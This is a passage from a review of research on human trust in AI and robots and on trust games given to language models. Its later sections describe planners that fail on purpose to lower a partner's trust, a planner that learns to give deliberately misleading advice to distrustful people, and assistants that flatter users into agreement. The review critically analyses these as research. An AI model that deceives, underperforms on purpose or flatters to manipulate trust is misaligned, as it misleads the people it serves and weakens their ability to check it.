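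*Show me the evidence* found a correlation of 0.43 between people's stated trust in an AI fact-checker and how often they followed its recommendations, so trust scores accounted for 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even this may overstate the connection, because the paper also reports negative correlations within the groups that saw different kinds of explanation, including −0.35 in two of them. If those figures are right, the overall correlation comes from differences between groups, and people who reported more trust than others in their group tended to follow the advice less often.

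Interviews suggest another reason for the gap. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI because it made things up, reasoned superficially and was weak at mathematics. They still used it heavily, and consulted human experts less often despite trusting them more, partly because of social barriers to asking them. Researchers who give questionnaires to language models also have to check whether the answers match the models' choices.

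### When people delegate to an agent

Delegating a task usually takes more trust than accepting a suggestion, because the agent acts on the person's behalf. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) asked 73 students to carry out 16 tasks on a website, such as editing a post, creating a user or deleting one. One group had only the ordinary web pages. A second could also ask an AI agent to do the task, and a third had the same agent and was told to use it as much as possible.

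Dizon and colleagues expected people to keep risky tasks for themselves but found no sign of this. Students sent the agent an average of 0.39 messages per deletion and 0.25 per update, and the differences between types of task were not statistically significant. The website existed only for the experiment, so a mistaken deletion probably mattered little to participants. The number of messages is also a crude measure of delegation, because a user can hand over a whole task in one short message and may send five when supervising closely.

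The differences between people were much larger. About half the variation in how much students used the agent came from stable differences between them, and accounting for the instruction to use it hardly changed that share. Some students who were told to use the agent used it for many tasks, while others rarely or never did.

Dizon and colleagues suspect that these differences reflect a general tendency to trust machines, but they did not measure trust. They cite research by Merritt and Ilgen in which this tendency predicted how much people used automation, but *Adjust for Trust* cites studies in which a person's propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI. The students may instead have differed in how used they were to chatbots. A questionnaire before the tasks could help separate these explanations.

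Students told to use the agent also made fewer clicks, averaging 5.7 per task compared with 10.0 for those without an agent, but they took about as long. People may therefore delegate to avoid tedious work even if they don't expect a better result.

### Reading trust from a conversation

Chat transcripts could show how trust develops without asking users extra questions. A user who asks for a source or repeats a calculation is checking the answer, and Dizon and colleagues suggest also looking for hesitation and conditional instructions. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that transcripts record what users say next, not most of their beliefs or later decisions. A user who replies "thanks" may accept the answer or may check it elsewhere.

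Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by recording students' answers before and after each conversation. Across their four experiments, which produced 3,563 conversations, about half of participants asked probing questions and 31% openly disagreed with their adviser. Counting only open disagreement would have missed many of the participants who were testing the advice.

When an assistant flattered the participant in its first message, the participant was more likely to end up agreeing with it, even after the researchers accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement. Still, warm agreement in a transcript could reflect the assistant's charm more than the quality of its answers.

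### Signals from the eyes, heart and brain

Body signals can be recorded continuously, and people have less control over them than over their answers to a questionnaire. The most established method is eye tracking, which assumes that people watch a machine less when they trust it more. In a study of automated parking by de Visser and colleagues, people spent more time watching a system they said they trusted less. Eye tracking only works if the machine's activity has its own place on the screen or in the room, so that a glance there clearly means the person is checking on the machine.

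Heart rate and sweating are harder to interpret because they also respond to stress and effort. Tenhundfeld and colleagues measured trust in a self-driving golf cart with questionnaires, behaviour and heart rate, and found little agreement among the three. Kohn and colleagues advise against using heart rate variability or sweating as a main measure of trust until better evidence supports them.

In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign of trust in the brain. They modified the flanker task, in which people see a row of letters such as HHSHH and press a button for the middle one while trying to ignore the rest. In their version, 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories watched what they believed was a machine-learning model do the task. The employees saw the target letter in white and then the model's answer in yellow,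 so a white S followed by a yellow H was an error.

Each participant watched four models, two that were right 60% of the time and two that were right 90% of the time. At each level, one model was equally accurate on both letters, and the other was more accurate on one of them. Half the participants knew in advance which letter that was. After each model, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical response to each answer, and the researchers averaged these responses to separate them from background activity.

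Participants said they trusted the 90% models more. Stites and colleagues had predicted that an early brain response associated with noticing errors would also be stronger for errors by these models, but they did not find this response. A slightly later response distinguished errors from correct answers but was about the same for both levels of accuracy. Only a third response, about half a second after the model's answer, was stronger for errors by the more accurate models.

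This third response may reflect surprise rather than trust. Errors by the 90% models were rare, and the brain responds similarly to many kinds of rare event, such as an unusual item in a series of ordinary ones. Participants also made no decisions based on the models' answers and had nothing to lose from errors, so the experiment could not show whether the response predicts reliance.

The link with stated trust was weak too. Stites and colleagues calculated 12 correlations between brain responses and trust ratings, one for each of three responses to each of four models. Only one was statistically significant, at −0.49, for a 60% model that favoured one letter. People with a weaker response to its errors tended to trust it more. The p-value was 0.032 after the researchers corrected for the four tests on each response. Correcting for all 12 would raise it to about 0.10, above the usual cutoff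 of 0.05. An earlier experiment by de Visser and colleagues had found that people with more trust showed a stronger response to errors, though it measured a different response. A strong reaction alone therefore does not show whether a person trusts a model more or less.

The method is also hard to carry out. Participants wore a cap with 32 electrodes, plus more electrodes around the eyes, in sessions of up to three hours. Blinks, movement and other noise spoiled 21.5% of the recordings on average, and more than three quarters for one participant. Researchers also have to know exactly when the person sees an error. That is easy when the model's answer is a single yellow letter, but an office worker reading a long report might notice a mistake gradually, or never. Systems that adapt to a user's trust in real time therefore need signals they can collect during ordinary work.

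## Agents that estimate a person's trust and act on it

During ordinary work, a robot can usually observe its own successes and failures, which change its partner's trust, and the partner's actions, which reveal that trust. It cannot observe the trust directly, so researchers treat it as a hidden state that the robot has to estimate. A robot with a good estimate can put off a delicate job that its partner would interrupt, or warn a partner who relies on it too much.

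Suppose a robot considers its supervisor equally likely to have high or low trust in it. In a difficult moment, a supervisor with high trust takes over the controls 10% of the time, and one with low trust 60% of the time. If the supervisor takes over, the probability of high trust falls from 0.5 to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or 0.14. If the supervisor does not take over, the probability rises to 0.69.

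But people's reliance on a robot also depends on their confidence in their own ability, so a supervisor who has become better at driving the robot may take over more often without trusting it less. A robot that estimated trust from takeovers alone would then wrongly lower its estimate.

### Three models of changing trust

*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes an early study by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated orange juice plant and rated their trust after each of 60 trials. Lee and Moray predicted each rating from the previous rating, the plant's recent performance, and any recent faults.

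OPTIMo, a model by Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek, also uses the person's behaviour to estimate trust. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that a program updates as events happen, much as in the supervisor example. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) fits a separate version to each person because people react differently to the same events. The data came from a large group of roboticists who supervised a robot and took over when it needed help. OPTIMo predicted their trust more accurately than several earlier models and could update its estimate in real time.

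*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) predicts a person's trust from the robot's record, without using the person's actions. Like some reputation systems, it uses a beta distribution and estimates trust as the count of good outcomes divided by the total count. But the starting counts can vary from person to person, and a failure can add more to the bad count than a success adds to the good one.

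Take a person who starts with counts of 2 and 2, adds 1 for each success and adds 3 for each failure.

| Event | Good count | Bad count | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Three successes | 5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| One failure | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Eight more successes | 13 | 5 | 0.72 |

One failure cancels the trust gained from three successes, and the robot then needs eight more successes to bring trust back above 0.71. The same failure lowers trust less later in the relationship. After 30 straight successes, it would lower trust only from 0.94 to 0.86.

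This person's trust would also settle below the robot's actual success rate. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time, the good count grows by an average of 0.9 per task and the bad count by 0.3, so predicted trust approaches 0.75. If the person's ratings reflect how reliable they think the robot is, they will keep underestimating it however much experience they have with it. Guo and Yang found that most people in their data gave failures more weight than successes.

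The data came from 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission. They steered four drones while looking for threats in the drones' images, with help from alerts that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. After every trial, they rated their trust. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang started from the values typical of the other 38, then adjusted them using the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

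The beta model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. However, Guo and Yang had removed the person's actions from OPTIMo so that all three models would use the same information. The beta model therefore estimates trust more accurately from a record of successes and failures, but OPTIMo might have done better with the person's actions, which it was designed to use.

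The beta model still needs people to report their trust. Its error was 0.059 when people gave a rating every second trial and 0.085 when they gave one every 25th trial. The model did not fit some people at all. A few gave ratings that swung widely, and four reported almost no trust throughout.

Other papers have extended the beta model. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) updates the trust estimate at every step of a task instead of waiting until the task succeeds or fails. *TIP* (2023) covers teams in which people also learn about a robot from one another, and assumes that people report their trust truthfully.

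Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, studied how people combine a machine's advice with their own judgement. Their 89 participants estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a moving display, received a recommendation, gave a second estimate, and then saw the correct answer. The researchers wanted to know how people respond when the advice is far from their own estimate. People might doubt themselves and move a larger fraction of the way towards the advice, or doubt the machine and move a smaller fraction.

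In at least one of the two phases with accurate advice, 77 of the 89 participants were best described as moving a fixed fraction of the way from their own estimate to the advice, however far apart the two were. A person who goes halfway would revise an estimate of 50% to 52% after advice of 54%, and to 55% after advice of 60%. This fraction is called the weight of advice, and an agent could estimate it from a series of revisions without asking the person about trust. But only 36 participants fitted this description in both phases, and the task was far more uniform than most situations in which people get advice. This averaging model also doesn't explain how the weight changes as people gain experience.

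| Model | Evidence it uses | People it was fitted to | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPTIMo | Robot's performance, person's takeovers and trust reports | A large group of roboticists, one at a time | Trust from moment to moment |
| Beta model of Guo and Yang | Robot's successes and failures, occasional trust ratings | 39 people with simulated drones | Trust rating after each task |
| Averaging model of Love and colleagues | Person's first estimate and the advice | 89 people judging colours | The person's second estimate |

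### Planning around trust

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that uses an estimate of a person's trust to choose its actions. A robot arm and a person clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person can either let it continue or move the object themselves. The team scores points as follows.

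| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot plans with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a method for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. It works like this:

1. The state consists of the objects left on the table, which the robot can see, and the person's trust from 1 to 7, which it can't. The robot keeps a probability for each level of trust.
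2. The robot reaches for an object.
3. The person steps in or stays put. This is the robot's evidence about trust, because people with low trust step in more often.
4. The robot moves the object, drops it, or gives way to the person. Success tends to raise trust and failure to lower it, so the robot updates its probabilities again.
5. The robot picks the next object to maximise the points it expects over the rest of the task, including the effect of each choice on later trust.

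To learn how trust changes and how it affects people's choices, Chen and colleagues had 222 people watch videos of the robot online and report their trust after each object.

The robot should start with the bottles because of how the task is scored. A person should let the robot take an object only if they think its chance of success is above the threshold for a single act of trust. That threshold is 0.75 for the glass, 0.67 for the can and zero for a bottle, since dropping a bottle carries no penalty.

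People do not follow such thresholds exactly, so Chen and colleagues assume that the probability of staying put rises smoothly with the expected score. Suppose a person thinks the robot has a 60% chance of succeeding with any object. Under their formula, the person would let it take a bottle 65% of the time but the glass only 14% of the time. If the robot took a few bottles successfully and this raised the person's estimate to 90%, they would let it take the glass 86% of the time. A robot that never fails would then earn an average of 2.6 points from the glass, compared with 0.4 if it had started with the glass.

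Chen and colleagues compared this planner with one that ignored trust and went for the most valuable object first. They tested both planners with 201 people who watched recorded videos online and 20 people who worked beside a real robot. The robot never failed in either experiment and did not receive people's trust ratings.

The trust-aware robot scored significantly higher in both the online and real-robot experiments. Online, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. With the real robot, nobody stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass.

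These results support starting with low-risk work, but they are weaker evidence that the robot needs to estimate trust. No group worked with a robot that always moved the bottles first, which might have done just as well. Average trust ratings also did not differ significantly between the two planners. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because early successes raise trust most, so the robot that began with the glass gained a lot of trust from people who let it continue.

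Adding trust to the model of people's choices improved its fit to the data only slightly. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit, rose from −156.4 to −153.4, but the model needed at least three more parameters. By the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters, the two versions are about equally good.

Two later papers apply the idea to other tasks, without replicating the table-clearing experiment. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), a robot plans its route to account for the possibility that a person with low trust may take over when the robot meets an incident. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a supervised robot must decide when to ask for assistance.

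### Failing on purpose

People may do better to trust a robot less if it often fails. Chen and colleagues ran simulations in which the robot dropped the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try would lose the team 7.8 points on average, so the team does better if the person steps in. The planner had the robot reach for the glass first, when people were most likely to step in.

Chen and colleagues then gave the robot the option of failing deliberately and reduced the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3. The planner now had the robot start with the can, to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person stepped in, trust was already low and the robot went on to the glass. If the person didn't step in, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles until the person was likely to step in for the glass.

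Over 10,000 simulated runs, this planner averaged −1.36 points, while one that tried to maximise trust averaged −1.65. More trust meant worse results, as one would expect with a partner that usually breaks the glass. No people took part, so the simulations do not show how someone would react to a robot that kept dropping bottles, and a real person might stop working with it.

### Warnings when reliance looks wrong

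An agent can also tell people when they seem to rely on it too much. In Okamura and Yamada (2020), *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint they could inspect the image themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time until a storm began after the sixth checkpoint, when its accuracy fell to 50%. An indicator on the screen showed the drone's reliability throughout.

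The program inferred over-trust from behaviour. It gave a warning if a participant chose the drone when a person would do better and had also done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Four groups received different warnings, and a fifth received none. The table shows how often people inspected the images themselves and how often the final answer was right.

| Warning | Own inspections in good weather | Own inspections in the storm | Correct answers in the storm |
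|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People who got no warning hardly changed their behaviour, despite the storm and the indicator. In all four groups that got warnings, people inspected significantly more images themselves in the storm than in good weather. But when Okamura and Yamada compared the groups during the storm, only the group shown the written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", inspected significantly more images themselves than the group with no warning. The group shown the message was also significantly better than the group with no warning at telling roads with potholes from roads without them, but the share of correct answers did not differ significantly.

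There was plenty of room for improvement, because people who inspected the images themselves during the storm were right nearly 90% of the time. The results cover 116 people. Okamura and Yamada left out 78 others, who had steered the drone off course and run out of time.

It is less clear that the warnings changed trust. Automatic inspection was faster and participants had a time limit, so some may have used the drone to save time rather than because they trusted it. The written message was also close to an instruction, and participants may have followed it without trusting the drone any less. This hardly matters for preventing errors, but people who only follow the message will go back to over-relying on the drone if the warnings stop.

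The method depends on knowing whether the person or the machine is better at the task in current conditions. Okamura and Yamada could set which was better themselves. They suggest a real system could estimate the machine's reliability from its sensors and the person's from practice sessions. Making these estimates would be harder for an assistant that answers many kinds of question.

### Explanations and repair

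An agent that estimates how much it can depend on a person could also tell the person its estimate. *The Impact of Explanations of Artificial Trust on Human-Agent Teamwork* (Guan, 2024) reports a test of this with 40 people in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. In one group, the agent explained how much it trusted the participant and how this affected its decisions, while in the other it described only what it was doing.

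The two groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the agent, their satisfaction with its explanations, or their team's performance. An experiment of this size could easily miss a benefit or harm that was not large. People who were more satisfied with the explanations trusted the agent more, but they may have liked the explanations because they already trusted it.

Guan describes a study by Centeio Jorge and colleagues in which the automation's failures lowered people's trust in it and also made those people less trustworthy as partners. When a person's conduct declines, the agent's own errors may therefore be the cause, and the agent could make things worse by trusting the person less.

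Guan also cites Kox and colleagues, who found that explanations together with expressions of regret helped repair trust after a robot or agent had let people down. A machine can easily express regret, but doing so does not make the next error less likely. An explanation is more useful if the person can learn from it when the failure will happen again.

An agent can instead change how it works. Xu built robots that switched to more cautious control when their estimate of the person's trust fell. Xu tested them with a simulated drone and with a vehicle in the field, and reports that they made teams more efficient, on measures that included the robot's performance and the person's workload and satisfaction.

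Better performance alone may restore trust only partly. Love and colleagues gave participants accurate advice, then inaccurate advice, then accurate advice again.

| Phase | Error of people's first estimates | Error of the advice | Weight people gave the advice | Error of people's second estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 3.06 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 1.58 |
| Inaccurate advice | 2.91 | 5.00 | 0.32 | 2.75 |
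| Accurate advice again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 1.79 |

By the last phase, people's own estimates had improved, but their second estimates were worse than at the start because they gave good advice less weight. If their errors were independent of the machine's, the best weight would have been roughly 0.3 for the inaccurate advice and above 0.9 for the accurate advice. People therefore gave poor advice close to the right weight, but gave good advice too little weight even before they had received any poor advice.

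Love and colleagues suggest a reason why trust is easier to lose than to regain. One bad recommendation disproves the belief that a machine is always accurate, but a good one is only weak evidence against the belief that it is erratic, because an erratic machine is sometimes right. On this account, people would regain trust in a repaired machine faster if they had a way to confirm the repair than if they had to notice a run of good answers.

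### When misleading advice pays

A planner's behaviour depends on what it assumes people do when they distrust it. In Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, a simulated robot and person search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site and advises the person whether to put on protective gear, which prevents injury but takes time. The team loses points for injuries and delays.

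The simulation uses the beta model of trust, with a failure counting twice as much as a success. The person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust. Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what the person does the rest of the time. In the disuse model, the person ignores the robot and uses their own judgement. In the reverse-psychology model, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

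Suppose trust is 0.2 and the robot has detected a threat. If people do the opposite of advice they distrust, the person has a 20% chance of wearing the protective gear when the robot recommends it and an 80% chance when the robot recommends against it, so the misleading advice protects the person better. When the threat appears, the person sees that the advice was wrong and trusts the robot even less, which makes misleading advice even more effective at the next site.

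A planner optimized only for the mission learned to lower some people's trust deliberately. Trust of 0.2 was almost as useful to it as trust of 0.8, because it could predict the person's response well in both cases. It had the least influence when trust was near 0.5. Failures changed trust faster than successes, so when trust was slightly above 0.5, the planner sometimes misled the person to reach a useful level of distrust sooner.

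The planner did not mislead people when it assumed the disuse model, in which a person who ignores the robot uses their own judgement instead. Bad advice can't steer such a person, so the robot gained only when the person believed it.

To correct the behaviour, Guo and colleagues gave the planner a bonus for recommendations that proved right and so raised trust. The bonus was about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing at the last. The table shows average results for a robot with accurate sensors and a person whose trust started at 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

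| What the planner assumes about distrustful people | Bonus for gaining trust | Score if people do the opposite | Score if people use their own judgement | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do the opposite | No | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| They do the opposite | Yes | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| They use their own judgement | No | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

The bonus stopped trust from collapsing but hardly raised it, and it lowered the team's score if people really did the opposite. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus barely changed the score and slightly raised final trust. Even with the bonus, the planner misled distrustful people at the last site, where it had no future trust to gain.

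It would be simpler for the planner to assume that people who distrust the robot use their own judgement. By these figures, that assumption earns a higher average score if more than about 53% of them do, and it leaves them with more than twice as much trust for the next mission. The simulation had no human participants, so it can't show the true share. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people use reverse psychology with one another, but someone who ignores a robot's advice seems more likely to use their own judgement than to do the exact opposite every time.

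### Honest and manipulative ways of winning trust

The bonus works in this simulation because only correct advice raises trust. Outside the simulation, flattery and a confident tone can raise trust too, so a planner that earned a bonus for trust itself could learn to flatter people. Rewarding accurate advice is safer, as is forbidding the agent from recommending anything it estimates to be wrong. A ban would also work at the last site, where the bonus is too small to matter.

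An honest method of influencing trust gives the person accurate evidence about how the agent will perform. One way to check whether a method is honest is to ask whether it would still work if the agent explained it. A robot could announce that it is starting with the bottles so that its partner can see how well it handles them, and the method would work just as well. The deliberate failures of Chen and colleagues' robot would stop working if the robot explained them, because a person who knew that it had dropped the bottles on purpose would no longer take this as a sign of clumsiness. The misleading advice of Guo and colleagues' robot would also stop working if the robot explained it.

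Deliberate failure is a hard case because it makes the person rightly wary of letting the robot carry the glass, but also leads them to believe, wrongly, that it can't carry a bottle. Chen and colleagues used deliberate failure partly because their robot arm could not speak. An agent that can speak could instead tell its partner that it usually drops glasses.

A robot that starts with easy tasks can also mislead people. Chen and colleagues represent trust as a single number for all objects, so success with bottles raises the estimate of how much a person trusts the robot with the glass too. This did no harm in their experiments with people, where the robot could handle every object. If it had been good with bottles and bad with glasses, starting with bottles would have encouraged people to rely on it where it was likely to fail. Success at an easy task justifies trusting a robot with a harder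 one only if it predicts success at the harder task.

An estimate of a person's trust can be used to encourage checking or to discourage it. Okamura and Yamada's program used it to find when people should check more, but a company could use it to find when customers are about to check, and reassure them. In Han and colleagues' simulations, defectors cheated once their partners had stopped checking. An agent that tracked its partner's trust would have a good idea of when its partner had stopped.

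## Trust games and questionnaires given to language models

Researchers give language models trust games and trust questionnaires in much the same words they use with people. Some want models to stand in for human participants, who cost more. Others want to know how a model will treat the people and agents it works with. A test may suit one purpose but not the other, because a model can imitate human players well without any steady tendency of its own.

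### Models playing the part of people

The best-known early study is *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), by Chengxing Xie and colleagues. They had models play versions of the trust game as 53 personas, with details such as a name, gender and address. They concluded that models show trust in these games, and that GPT-4 in particular resembled human trustors closely enough to make it feasible to simulate human trust. They also examined whether models trusted people and other agents differently, and whether outside manipulation could change the models' trust.

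How closely a model's play resembles people's depends heavily on its persona. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 sent a median of 70% of its money in the earlier study, where it played 53 personas. Between November 2023 and January 2024, Ou and colleagues had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games without a persona, as a selfish player and as an unselfish one. ChatGPT-4 sent about as much as in the earlier study when it played an unselfish person, and much less in the other two conditions. The persona made more difference than the choice of chatbot or the version of the game. A researcher could therefore get the same model to match a generous group of people or a wary one by changing its persona.

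A simulated person should at least behave as the model expects such a person to. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* with two sizes of Llama 3.1 and with Gemma 2. They asked each model how traits such as age, education and openness affect trust, then had it play the first player as 50 different personas. They compared the order of the amounts it sent with the order it had predicted, using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

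The larger Llama's correlation was typically about 0.5. When asked about trust in general, it ranked age groups in the reverse of the order its own personas produced. Some of these correlations are crude, because a trait with only two values, such as being a US citizen or not, can only give 1 or −1. But the models also misjudged how much the traits mattered. When forecasting how many dollars different people would send, all three overestimated the share of the variation due to openness by more than 50 percentage points.

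Mannekote and colleagues then put each model's stated beliefs into its instructions before it played. The correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.8 for the larger Llama and from 0.4 to 1 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.4 to almost zero for Gemma. When the researchers supplied slightly altered beliefs instead, the personas' behaviour matched those beliefs poorly in all three models. A social scientist therefore cannot simulate a population in which older people are more trusting simply by telling the model that they are. The models also predicted their own moves poorly in a game of several rounds, and their predictions were usually worse for later rounds.

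### Stated trust and behaviour

*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* compares three measures of one model's trust in another. Maarten Buyl and colleagues ran the tests in July 2025 with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since replaced. Each model dealt with a copy of itself. The researchers tried to win the trustor's trust in three ways:

- The trustee chatted with it for three turns to build rapport.
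- The trustor received a friendly conversation that the researchers had written, as though it had taken part.
- The trustor's instructions described an existing relationship, such as a long collaboration. In some versions a chat followed.

Buyl and colleagues then measured trust with a questionnaire, investment games and attempts at persuasion. The questionnaire had 18 questions from a scale designed for people in close relationships, such as "Do I behave in a consistent manner?" The 36 investment games had budgets of $10, $1,000 or $100,000. In the persuasion test, the trustee argued against the answer the trustor would normally give, and the researchers counted how often the trustor changed its answer. Some questions were contentious or factual, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere, and others asked which of two politicians had done more good. The arguments were the same in every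 condition, so any extra success came from the attempt to build trust.

All the approaches made the models easier to persuade, but their effects on the other measures varied. GPT-4o and Gemini expressed more faith in the trustee after a chat, while DeepSeek's questionnaire answers barely changed. Only Gemini became much more willing to invest, and DeepSeek invested less when the stakes were high. Combining a chat with a description of a relationship was the most effective approach for persuasion but the least effective at increasing investment.

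Buyl and colleagues also ranked the versions of their approaches by their effect on each measure. A version that worked well on one persuasion task tended to work well on the other, and rankings were also similar across the parts of the questionnaire. But the correlations between the questionnaire, the games and the persuasion tasks ranged from weak to strongly negative. A developer therefore could not use the questionnaire to find out which approaches make an agent easy to persuade. These correlations compare ways of building trust, so they do not show that models with high questionnaire scores invest less than models with low ones.

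The questionnaire was especially prone to flattering answers because the trustee itself asked the questions. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the answers mainly reflect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell its partner what the partner would like to hear. Persuasion is also an imperfect measure of trust. Gemini changed its answer to 78% of the contentious questions when no attempt had been made to build its trust, so many of its answers may not have been firm to begin with.

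*Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* (Plebe, 2026) found a similar gap between words and actions in 19 mostly older models. Each model rated 12 statements from a human scale, such as "It is easy for me to trust others." Most scored close to or slightly above the human average of 5.03 out of 7.

The models then managed a team that had to fight a fire, run a farm or run a school. In each round, a program chose a task and proposed one team member at a time, and the model accepted or rejected each proposal. After every assignment, the model received the result and updated its notes on that team member. For each task, three of the six members almost always succeeded and the other three almost always failed. A manager with perfect judgement would therefore accept about half of the proposals.

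Llama-2-7B had the lowest trust score on the questionnaire but accepted 74% of proposals, more than any other model. It often chose people who were unsuited to the task, though it completed about 70% of its tasks. Qwen2.5-7B had among the highest trust scores on the questionnaire but accepted only 24% of proposals. Gemma-2-9B accepted 10% and completed the fewest tasks, because it often assigned nobody.

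Plebe attributes the high questionnaire scores to training that rewards models for sounding cooperative. The acceptance rates are more useful because they come from choices that affect whether the team succeeds, but they also depend on how well a model uses its notes. When Plebe removed the notes about how each person had done on each task, models accepted far fewer proposals. So a low acceptance rate may mean that a model is wary or that it cannot identify who is competent.

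### Inferring a prior from a chain of forecasts

Instead of asking a model how trusting it is, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, infer its prior from a chain of forecasts. The method resembles a game of telephone, in which a message drifts towards what the players expect to hear. It works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a starting return rate, such as 80%.
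2. A program simulates five trust games in which the first players send $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. The money triples, and each dollar the second player receives has an 80% chance of coming back.
3. The model sees these five exchanges and predicts what fraction a second player will return in a new one.
4. The program simulates five fresh exchanges, using the model's prediction as the return rate. The model sees only these and makes another prediction.
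5. The process continues for 30 rounds.

The second players in each round receive $75 altogether. If they return *y* dollars, a model that follows the rules of probability would predict a return rate of

(*a* + *y*) / (*a* + *b* + 75).

Here *a* and *b* are the prior's starting counts of dollars returned and dollars kept, as in a beta reputation system.

Second players in human trust games return 37% of what they receive on average, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points between experiments. In a prior with this average and spread, *a* is about 6.3 and *b* is about 10.7. If the starting rate is 80%, the second player returns about $60, and the model predicts (6.3 + 60) / 92, or 72%. Its next prediction is about 66%, and by the twentieth round it is close to 38%. The starting rate fades because the model's later inputs don't include the early exchanges, while its prior affects every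 prediction.

The chain recovers the full spread of the prior only if the model's predictions vary as much as its uncertainty warrants. If the model in this example always gave its single best estimate, the predictions would still settle around 37%, but with a standard deviation of about 8 points instead of 11. The method therefore measures a model's average expectation more reliably than it measures how sure the model is.

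Yan and colleagues ran 270 chains for each of 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026, with starting rates from 10% to 90%. They included models from the GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 3.5, Llama and Qwen families. Most chains settled within 20 rounds. GPT-4.1's prior came closest to the human distribution. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns than people actually make. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B each had a prior with two peaks, which would fit two different kinds of player.

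Yan and colleagues tested whether such a prior predicts behaviour by having GPT-4.1 play the second player after seeing one earlier exchange. They then predicted the fraction it would return, starting from three priors.

| Prior used to predict GPT-4.1's returns | Typical error | Correlation with its actual returns |
|---|---|---|
| Every return rate equally likely | 0.161 | 0.79 |
| Taken from human experiments | 0.127 | 0.82 |
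| Elicited from GPT-4.1 | 0.119 | 0.82 |

The human prior reduced the error by 21% compared with treating every rate as equally likely, and GPT-4.1's own prior reduced it by only another 6%. A researcher who looked up the human average would have predicted GPT-4.1 almost as well without running any chains. But GPT-4.1's prior resembled people's more than any other model's did, so it could not improve much on the human prior. A model with an unusual prior, such as Qwen2.5-72B, would have been a better test.

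The method also probably does not measure a model's own trustworthiness, as Yan and colleagues intend it to. They prompt the model to imagine it is a behavioural economist and predict what another player will return. A person can expect strangers to return very little and still return half themselves. The prediction is closer to what a first player needs to decide whether to trust the second.

GPT-4.1's forecasts helped predict its own returns, which is some evidence for the researchers' interpretation. But GPT-4.1 may have returned what it considered normal, especially since it had just seen an example of what another player did. Researchers could have all 20 models both forecast and play, to test whether those that expect low returns also give low returns.

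GPT-4.1's forecasts changed with the description of the first player. It predicted that a player described as neither warm nor competent would get back about 18% of the money, compared with 20% for one described as only competent, 35% for one described as only warm, and 45% for one described as both. Yan and colleagues suggest that people may judge partners in a similar way, but the experiment had no human participants.

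### Changing what a model expects of people

A model presumably learns what to expect of people from its training text, which now includes many accounts of how people use AI. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested whether changing such accounts changes how a model treats people. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, a model with openly available weights, on four collections of about 12,000 invented articles, forum threads and other documents.

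The collections described the same tasks and users but gave the users different motives. In the prosocial collection, for example, researchers use AI to review the literature and share findings with the public, while in the antisocial one they use it to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. In the other two collections, users pursued legitimate personal goals or only wanted to finish the task. The experimenters trained three copies on each collection.

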